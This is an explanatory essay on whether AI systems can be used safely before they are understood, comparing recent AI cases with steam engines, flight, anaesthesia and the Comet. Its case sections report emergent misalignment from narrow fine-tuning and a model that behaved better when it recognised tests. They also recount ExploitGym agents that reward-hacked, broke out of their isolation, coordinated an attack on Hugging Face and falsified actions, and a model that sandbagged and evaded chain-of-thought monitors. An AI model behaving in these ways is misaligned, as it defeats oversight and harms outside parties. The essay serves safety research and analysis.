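In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as one would expect, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Such a model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, so the fine-tuning had not simply undone its safety training.

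Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also cite a study by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

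Wang and colleagues call the effect surprising because the obvious description of the training ("writing insecure code") is so different from the obvious description of the result ("being generally evil"). They wrote this after the discovery, so it is weaker evidence than a wrong forecast recorded beforehand.

Their explanation came within six months of Betley's paper. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning:

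1. They ran the same 44 test questions through both versions and measured how much each of 2.1 million features had increased.
2. They took 1,000 features that had increased strongly and artificially strengthened each one in the original model, to see whether its answers became misaligned.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect, and confirmed that weakening them made the misaligned models behave better.
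4. They read the texts in which each of the ten was most active.

Wang and colleagues named the most influential feature the "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others related to sarcasm. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

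Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model gives a weight of 1% to a villain who writes insecure code 90% of the time, and 99% to an ordinary assistant who does so 2% of the time. If it updated by Bayes' rule, one insecure answer would raise the villain's weight to

0.01 × 0.9 ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 31%

and a second would raise it to about 95%. Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but making the villain more likely is one way to reduce the loss on such data.

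The explanation also helped predict misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, they detected no misalignment until 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, were bad. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5% were bad. It was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

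However, Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. When they ranked the features without those questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. But they did not know whether anyone could confirm what such features do without first knowing the bad behaviour, as people would have to if the misbehaviour were unforeseen.

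Later work has mostly supported the account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. When they strengthened a single feature, up to 62% of the model's answers were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding the relevant patterns before any misaligned version of the model existed, which makes it more likely that the patterns help cause misalignment and don't just describe it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

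The mechanism is still unsettled. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, and proposes an experiment to test whether the assistant can shift towards a harmful character without such damage. Even so, of the three cases, this one best supports Position B. Within months, researchers found a cause they could manipulate, and it gave warnings that ordinary tests missed, though all of them concerned behaviour closely related to the original surprise.

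### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the new model misbehaved in none. More than 80% of the time, it also remarked that the situation looked like a test.

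Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes the fall to 0% as unexpected. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave worse when it doesn't recognise one. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns of activation connected with being tested and suppressed them one at a time. Suppressing the most effective pattern raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to 8–9%, but for most patterns the rate stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model.

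DeepMind's team says this revealed that the model "did in fact" show misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%. The system card doesn't fully support this, because the figure is the highest of many attempts, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate an effect. Anthropic also acknowledges that the suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning. But the result of zero out of 100 didn't prove perfect behaviour, since a test that small can miss a rate of a few percent.

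Other tests gave different results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned that it might be in a test and never misbehaved. Suppression raised its misbehaviour to a few percent, while Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, suppression made no difference. The improvement over Sonnet 4 therefore seems partly real and partly due to Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests.

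This explanation took the least time of the three, since Anthropic had it before the model's release, but it was also the least complete. The researchers had shown that recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, but they wrote that they did "not yet understand" the mechanism. They noted that the model need not have been trying to deceive testers, since recognising a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles.

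These findings helped Anthropic judge the results of its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which also remarked on being tested in similar scenarios. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

Explaining models' behaviour was less help in changing it. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training material that it suspected of teaching models to recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version, when allowed to reason before answering, mentioned being tested in 17.1% of scenarios, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But the rate in Anthropic's own tests rose again during training and ended up similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic could not fully determine why, and suspected that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a request had made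 it consider testing as one. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested now affected its behaviour less, so removing the material may have done some good. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased internal research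 model.

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026). The attack ended on 13 July. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, and the main reports followed on 26 August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing the agents' reasons for acting. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them trace how a plan spread.

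Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's creators had not realised that some of the specified flaws could not be used as intended. Those agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI had not set one up to do so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because it might help the other agents.

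METR's investigators concluded that stealing solutions to the tests was not the agents' main motive for breaking in, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This corrected the first public explanation, reported by The Decoder in late July, that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis, even though about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. METR says the analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were describing. About 7% of the records contained actions that an agent had falsified, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments.

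More importantly, the investigation did not cover how training had produced these tendencies. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's report as describing a model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists persistence among its lessons, along with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. This explanation is plausible, but METR could not test it by giving the main model tasks that could be solved and seeing whether it still cheated, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident.

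The incident was more predictable than it first looked. Several researchers told METR that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". At least part of the failure was therefore a slow response to behaviour people had already seen, which a better theory of neural networks would not have fixed. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. The explanation should help developers anticipate similar trouble when they give persistent agents impossible tasks, but METR's report came too late for it to be tested on the Anthropic and Meta cases.

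One part of the incident concerns capability. METR thinks the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Testing one copy of a model may therefore underestimate what a thousand copies can do together. However, METR finds it hard to tell how much the cooperation helped, and the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer by the end of the period METR investigated.

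### Written reasoning as evidence

Wang and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers explained the other two cases by changing something inside a model and watching how its behaviour changed, but METR's investigators explained the Hugging Face incident by reading records of what the agents had done and written. Such records can help investigators work out why the agents acted as they did, but they may leave out the real reason, and they don't show what was happening inside the model.

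One of Anthropic's experiments shows how written reasoning can be incomplete. Given an opportunity to delete incriminating files, Sonnet 4.5 refused and didn't mention that it might be in a test. When the researchers suppressed an activation pattern related to testing, the model deleted the files. It may therefore have originally refused partly because it recognised the test, even though it didn't write this in its reasoning.

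Still, investigators could reconstruct the motives of hundreds of agents in a few weeks because the agents had written out their reasoning. The agents in METR's records put a lot of effort into disguising their actions but little into disguising their reasoning. Investigators may not be able to count on this in future. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect by reading its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them when carrying out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease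 in monitorability "substantial".

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says the model breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the company concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

The design of future models could make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of their work without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an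 industry-wide standard.

This is a problem for Position B because developers can make models harder to study while making them more capable. People may well learn more over time about a technology that stays equally open to study. But if models' written reasoning becomes less informative before researchers can explain their internal computation well enough to rely on that instead, people could understand the models of 2027 less well than those of 2025.

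### What case reports leave out

Three cases can't show how often AI systems surprise their developers, because companies and journalists report surprises and have little reason to report a release where nothing unexpected happened. If five models behaved unexpectedly and each got a published report, readers would see five reports whether developers had released 50 models or 500. The rate of surprises would be 10% with 50 models and 1% with 500.

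Researchers probably also explain odd behaviour less often than published work suggests, because teams that fail to find a cause may move on without publishing. Companies also control much of the evidence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR admits that it took care not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

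The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the investigations. If companies also published how many models and test runs the logs covered, outsiders could calculate how often incidents happen and what share have been explained.

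## Whether earlier technologies were understood after they were built

A few cases from two years can't show how people come to understand a technology over decades, so supporters of Position B point to older inventions. They are right that engineers and doctors have often used things long before anyone could explain them. Steam engines ran for 112 years before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of a theory of heat engines, and anaesthetists still can't fully explain why their patients lose consciousness. But these inventions were not always safe to use in the meantime. Much of the improvement in safety came from testing, wide safety margins and strict rules, which were often introduced only after people had died.

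### Who makes the argument

LeCun has made the historical argument for years. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) contrasts his view with that of Ali Rahimi, an AI researcher who thinks the field, like alchemy, relies more on tricks than on analysis. LeCun considers this a normal stage that many sciences have gone through. The column adds the example of ships, which people built and improved for millennia before anyone wrote down the equations of fluid motion in the 19th century.

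LeCun likes to compare AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says they needed no separate science of safety, because a better engine is also a more reliable one. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he says that people who fear AI imagine engineers building the first transatlantic jet and filling it with a thousand passengers without a test flight.

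The turbojet parallel is weaker than it sounds, because engineers already had thermodynamics when the first jet aircraft flew in 1939 and knew what each part of the engine was for. They still needed materials and designs that would last, but developers of language models also lack an explanation of how their models work. LeCun agreed on the podcast that language models "are not controllable", and his plan for safety concerns a different kind of AI, which would choose its outputs by optimising an objective with guardrails built in. The decades of refinement he describes would therefore mostly go into systems that nobody has yet designed.

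He also gives automatic emergency braking as an example of AI that people already use well. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says these systems use neural networks to recognise obstacles and credits them with a 40% fall in frontal collisions. But the study he cites measured rear-end crashes at low speed, and it appeared in 2015, too early to show much about braking systems that rely on neural networks.

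Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a different reason for optimism in 2019, when he was a doctoral student. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he said that AI systems would probably become easier to interpret as they became more powerful. He argued that a system trained on a narrow task can succeed with odd features that are useless elsewhere, such as an image classifier's detector for "lemon tennis balls", but that a system that deals with much more of the world should need concepts that people also use, such as objects, causes and deception. Shah called this a raw intuition and expected AI to move beyond human concepts eventually. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, described the belief as unusual.

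Evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's researchers could redirect the reasoning of their larger models more reliably than that of a smaller one, which fits Shah's view, but GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's. Shah has also become more guarded. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he said one of his original worries was that models might come to reason in an alien way that people struggle to follow.

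Narayanan and Kapoor argue more from how slowly technologies spread than from how well they are understood. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to electricity, which brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They catalogued about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods.

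One of their examples shows why hospitals and banks might hesitate. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned to take into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

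If people wait to use a technology until they can trust it, slow progress in the science of AI may be good enough. But waiting protects people only from harm caused by using AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the main source of risk. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of an unreleased model, so slow adoption would not have prevented it.

### Five technologies and their theories

The table compares the first practical use of five technologies with the first theory that explained the main effect well.

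| Technology | First use | Adequate theory | Gap | What protected users meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 (Thomas Newcomen) | 1824 (Carnot) | 112 years | Low pressures at first, then safety valves and stronger boilers |
| Powered flight | 1903 (the Wright brothers) | 1918 (Ludwig Prandtl's theory of wings) | 15 years | Wind tunnels and test flights |
| Aspirin | 1899 (Bayer) | 1971 (John Vane) | 72 years | Limits on doses, and experience with similar drugs |
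| General anaesthesia | 1846 (ether) | Still incomplete | 180 years so far | Trained staff who watched pulse and breathing, and later electronic monitors |
| Jet airliner (the Comet) | 1952 | 1961 (a law of crack growth) | 9 years | Strength tests, which missed the main danger |

"Adequate" is a matter of judgement. Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid, and someone who insists on the modern laws of thermodynamics would put the date around 1850 and the gap at 138 years.

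The computer scientist Richard Gabriel, quoted in DRMacIver (2018), points out that engineers began developing the steam engine while scientists held theories of combustion and heat that nobody now accepts. But the engineers had some useful science from the start, and only the general theory came late. Scientists had shown that the atmosphere has weight before Newcomen built his engine, which used that weight to push down a piston after the steam beneath it had condensed. James Watt, who later greatly reduced the engine's fuel use, was a friend of Joseph Black, who had measured how much heat water absorbs when it boils. Historians disagree about how much Watt's invention owed to Black.

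Carnot's theory matters here for another reason, which is that it gave the steam engine a ceiling. In modern form, it states that

largest share of heat an engine can turn into work = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 1 − 313/423, or about 26%. Newcomen's engines had achieved about 1% at best. For over a century, engineers had no theory that told them how efficient an engine could become, and when they got one, the limit was far above the early machines. This is the kind of theory that Position A says is missing for AI, and the steam engine shows that it can arrive long after the machine.

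The gap was much shorter for flight, partly because the Wright brothers could experiment cheaply. ACM Ubiquity's *Your Science T-Shirt Doesn’t Fly* recounts that they asked the Smithsonian Institution for research papers and got little of value. A 1738 law relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, but that law alone is not enough to design a wing. So the brothers tested about 200 small wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel. They could compare the lift of two wings without a complete theory of why one was better.

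Explaining how aspirin works did not reveal all its risks. Vane showed that the drug blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and fever. But in the early 1980s doctors were still learning that aspirin could contribute to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages children's brains and livers. Researchers found the link by comparing the medicines taken by children with the syndrome and by other children, and could warn parents without a theory of the disease.

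Anaesthetists also learned to predict a drug's strength without knowing how it worked. Around 1900, two scientists working separately found that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This rule works well for many drugs. Researchers have since found proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics act on, but they still can't fully explain how this makes a patient unconscious. Some early patients died while doctors were gaining experience with the drugs. In 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy 15-year-old, died after inhaling chloroform for the removal of a toenail. Surgery became far safer as training, drugs and monitoring improved, even though no one could fully explain how anaesthetics work.

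The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how a test can mislead. Engineers had known since the 19th century that metal can crack under repeated loads even if it survives a larger load once. De Havilland, the manufacturer, had tested a section of cabin with thousands of simulated flights. But it had already subjected that section to unusually high pressure, which stretched the metal slightly at its weakest points and made it last longer than an ordinary cabin. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators then put a whole aircraft in a water tank and varied the pressure until the cabin split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

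A few years later, Paul Paris and colleagues found a law for such cracks:

crack growth per flight = C·(ΔK)^m

Here ΔK measures how much the stress at the tip of the crack changes during a flight, and C and m depend on the metal. If m is 4, a crack under 50% more stress grows about five times as fast (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). De Havilland had underestimated the stress near the corners of openings in the cabin, and even a moderate error could have drastically shortened the aircraft's life. The investigators found the cause without this law, which engineers later used to decide how often to inspect aircraft for cracks.

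### What boilers needed besides a theory

Making steam boilers safe took more than understanding why they exploded. High-pressure boilers spread quickly in the United States in the early 19th century, particularly on riverboats, and many exploded. In the 1830s the federal government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. Researchers there tested the popular explanations and rejected the idea that water in an overheated boiler turned into an explosive gas. An 1852 law required inspections and pressure limits for passenger steamboats, but the disasters continued. In 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people.

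Boilers in factories kept exploding too. One at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905. Massachusetts soon wrote statewide rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a national code in 1915. The laws of thermodynamics, by then more than 60 years old, explained how much work an engine could do but not which worn seam would fail.

The code relied on a simple formula and a large margin. For a thin cylindrical boiler,

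bursting pressure = S·t ÷ r

where S is the strength of the metal, t its thickness and r the radius of the boiler. Take steel with a strength of 380 million pascals, 12 millimetres thick, around a boiler with a radius of 0.6 metres. The boiler should burst at 7.6 million pascals, about 75 times atmospheric pressure. With a safety factor of five, as in the code, its owner could run it at only 15 times atmospheric pressure. Even if hidden corrosion had destroyed three quarters of its strength, it would still hold up to about 19. The margin protected people from faults that nobody had found or explained.

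This is the best historical support for Position B, but it depends on measuring how far a machine is from failure. Nobody can say that an AI system has a fifth of the capability that would make it dangerous. Developers can test for particular dangerous abilities and stop some way short of them, but the safety margin is then only as reliable as the tests.

Boiler codes also worked because inspectors and insurers could enforce them. Shah opposes firm safety commitments by AI companies because the best measures keep changing and companies can abandon their promises anyway. He says that a few years ago researchers liked the idea of training models on more AI safety papers so they could help with the research, but that the usual view now is that developers should filter such papers out. He would prefer outside evaluators who know a company's work in detail. Engineers revised the boiler codes too.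 Changing knowledge is a reason to update rules regularly, but it doesn't require leaving them to the companies.

The phrase "iterative refinement" can obscure the deaths involved. TIME added an editor's note to LeCun's account of the airliner, which said that the trial and error had caused thousands of passenger deaths. Whether people used these technologies "well" before they understood them depends on how one weighs those deaths against the benefits.

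### Systems whose parts people understood

Some technologies kept surprising people who understood every component. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. Operators believed it had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Thinking the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these events was ordinary, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

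Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, where a problem spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact.

Programmers can read every line of a large software system and still fail to predict what it will do. In January 1990 a fault in AT&T's telephone network blocked about half of its long-distance calls for nine hours. When one switch recovered from a minor problem, it sent messages to its neighbours. A mistake in a recent update caused any switch that received two such messages in quick succession to shut down, and when that switch recovered, its own messages shut down others. The mistake was a single misplaced instruction, but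 the programmers had not predicted what more than a hundred copies of the program would do together.

Financial markets behaved similarly on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, automated high-frequency trading probably played a part in this "Flash Crash", and the crash led to new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a good example of regulation catching up with a new danger. The episode also fits Perrow's account, because on 24 August 2015 the new rules halted trading more than 1,200 times, and the halts made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

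Perrow's theory is hard to test, because almost any disaster looks complex and tightly coupled afterwards, and he had no way to measure either property in advance. He counted aircraft among the risky systems, yet flying has become far safer since 1984. Complex systems can therefore become much safer with enough investigation. Still, Perrow's systems are a better comparison for AI agents than the turbojet is, because the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents passing plans to each other.

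LeCun accepts that knowing the parts is often not enough to predict the whole. He told Manyika that in practice nobody can derive the properties of many materials from quantum mechanics. For example, two sheets of carbon one atom thick become a superconductor when one is turned by 1.1 degrees relative to the other, and physicists find this extremely hard to explain. In his view, scientists make progress by choosing a level of description at which they can make predictions and ignoring the rest. Such a description could be enough to operate AI safely under familiar conditions, but it is less useful for predicting a new model that behaves in ways nobody has measured.

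### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Shah himself doubts that comparisons help much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he thinks machine learning models differ in important ways from everything people compare them to, and that nobody has a very compelling argument that AI will be dangerous by default, or that it will be safe by default.

AI capability has recently doubled every few months by METR's measure, whereas the gaps in the table run from nine years to more than a century. This speed matters less if explanations carry over from one model to the next, as Carnot's theory applied to all steam engines. Suppose researchers take two years to explain a model and companies release a new one every six months. If 80% of an explanation remains true with each new release, 41% of it will apply to the latest model when they finish (0.8⁴). If only half remains true each time,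 6% will. Nobody has measured this rate for language models, and it could change suddenly if developers switched to a new architecture.

In other ways AI is easier to study than anything in the table. Researchers can inspect a network and rerun it, which no doctor can do with a patient under anaesthetic. AI can also do some of the research. These are good reasons to expect a shorter gap between building and understanding than in the historical cases. But full access has not yet been enough to explain some networks with only a few hundred parameters, and AI assistance may speed up building new models as much as explaining them.

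A second difference is that people could recover from a boiler explosion or a plane crash. In a post reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people "but will not wipe out humanity". His opponents deny this. Koçak and colleagues find that LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so the disagreement is about whether learning from failure would be possible. If each of 100 successive designs has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through all 100 without one is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). An aircraft industry can survive a disaster and learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone.

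Shah replied in 2019 that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that researchers would fix the underlying problem each time. He pointed out that a great deal of research on fairness followed after people noticed AI making unfair decisions. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that no engineer knows how a future system might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 partly supports Shah's view, since it was a recoverable failure that led to detailed reports. But small failures help only if people act on them, and developers had responded too slowly to warning signs they saw weeks before the attack.

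The third difference is that an AI system, unlike a boiler, can behave better when it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did, at least partly because it recognised the test. Prospect reports Kokotajlo's claim that developers have caught AI systems saying things the systems almost certainly knew were false. In the December 2025 interview, Shah accepted that an AI might do nothing suspicious until it was powerful enough to succeed. Safety methods would then have to work the first time it mattered, on a system more powerful than any developers had tried them on. He still thinks researchers can make progress on oversight and interpretability beforehand, but he considers success with today's models weak evidence about future ones.

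The Comet's cabin passed its test because of an unintended effect of how de Havilland had prepared it, and the investigators could correct that with a better test. An AI that recognises when it is being tested could pass the better test too. Doctors and regulators have faced similar problems, because bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics and traders change their strategies once others discover them. Both groups have managed quite well for long periods, but they have had to keep finding new methods.

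### Which cases people remember

A list of only the technologies that people eventually explained leaves out the slowest cases, so it suggests that explanation comes in the end. In the table, the average gap for the four explained cases is 52 years. Including anaesthesia, which has gone 180 years without a complete theory, raises the average to about 78 years, and that figure will keep growing until someone completes one.

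It also leaves out technologies that people abandoned. Doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide from 1957, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before companies withdrew it around 1961. Researchers did eventually identify the main protein through which the drug causes these defects, but only in 2010, about half a century later and too late to help the affected families.

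Someone could just as easily choose only examples in which theory came first, and conclude that powerful technology requires it. Physicists had a theory of radio waves before anyone built a radio, and the nuclear bomb, the example on the If Anyone Builds It website, also needed theory first. Satellite navigation depends on Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity. Without it, the positions on a phone would drift by about seven miles a day, according to Quanta Magazine.

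A fairer test would take all the technologies introduced in some period without a good theory and count how many were later explained, how many were abandoned, and how many stayed in use unexplained. Even that count would be little help in predicting how capable AI will become, because technologies developed without a good theory have had very different outcomes. Early steam engineers and alchemists both worked for generations without an adequate theory, yet the engineers' machines became thousands of times more powerful and the alchemists never turned lead into gold.

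## Whether complete understanding is a reasonable standard

Supporters of Position B say that nobody has ever completely understood a complex technology, so the gaps in what people know about AI are not unusual. They are right if complete understanding means being able to explain or predict everything a system does. But it can also mean other things, some of which are much more reasonable to ask for. Both sides also face the problem that someone could understand today's model completely and still not know what the next one will be able to do.

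### Five meanings of "complete"

A person who demands complete understanding of a language model could want any of these:

- To know every parameter. The model's developer already does, and if the company publishes the parameters, so can anyone else.
- To simulate the model. Anyone with the parameters and enough chips can feed in a text and get the model's output, but this takes as much work as running the model, because it is running the model.
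- To explain each output in terms a person can use. Anthropic's researchers thought they had managed this, in part, for about a quarter of the prompts they traced.
- To predict everything the model will do without running it. Nobody has a general way to do this even for Rule 30, which fits in one sentence.
- To rule out one kind of behaviour on every possible input. This can be easy. If a chatbot's software cuts off every reply after 1,000 tokens, it can't write a whole novel in one reply, and nobody has to look inside the model to know that. It is much harder to be sure that the model will never help with a cyberattack, because that depends on what its words mean.

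Developers can know every parameter of a model and simulate it perfectly without being able to explain any of its answers. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford warn in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes confuse seeing a system with knowing how it works.

Philosophers of science studied this problem in computer simulations before language models became important. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the facts that matter for judging its results. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, asks whether opacity belongs to the system or to the situation of the people using it. Humphreys defines it as a relation between a process and a person, so an unchanged process can become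 less opaque to someone who learns more about it.

Humphreys also describes a stronger kind, essential opacity, in which a person's nature prevents them from ever knowing all the relevant elements. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the ordinary kind "weak" and argues that opacity comes in degrees. Without degrees, the definition would be too crude to be useful here, because someone who lacked one relevant fact out of a thousand would be in the same position as someone who lacked all of them, and nearly every machine would be opaque to nearly everyone.

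Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides transparency, the opposite of opacity, into three kinds:

1. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, for instance that it sorts names by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.
2. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Being able to read the code is not enough.
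3. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. In 1994 some Pentium chips divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and got 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A programmer could have understood her program perfectly and still been baffled by the result, because the fault was in the chip.

Developers of language models do well on run transparency because they can record the input and random choices behind an answer and repeat the calculation. Functional transparency is more complicated because, as Creel notes, a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns. Developers wrote the learning algorithm but mostly don't know the learned one. They also lack structural transparency for the learned algorithm, since they can't work out how the parameters carry out an algorithm they haven't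 identified.

Humphreys wrote in 2004 that where opacity can't be removed, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". Scientists would then improve their models by trial and error, treating the connection between a model and its results as a black box. Creel thinks this gives up too early, because partial transparency is often available and often enough. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors record about 600 million particle collisions a second and algorithms discard all but 100 of them. Some physicists have considered using neural networks to choose which to keep. If nobody can reconstruct why a network discards collisions, physicists can't easily check whether it is discarding evidence of something new. To check that, they need to know the network's criteria but not every parameter.

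### Degrees of understanding and useful falsehoods

The philosopher Christoph Kelp treats complete understanding as an ideal limit. In "Understanding Phenomena" (2015), he says a person would have maximal understanding of something if they knew everything about it and how all those facts were connected. Real people approach this limit to different degrees, and we say someone "understands" a thing when they are close enough to do whatever task is at issue. For example, a plumber can understand a boiler well enough to repair it but not well enough to design one.

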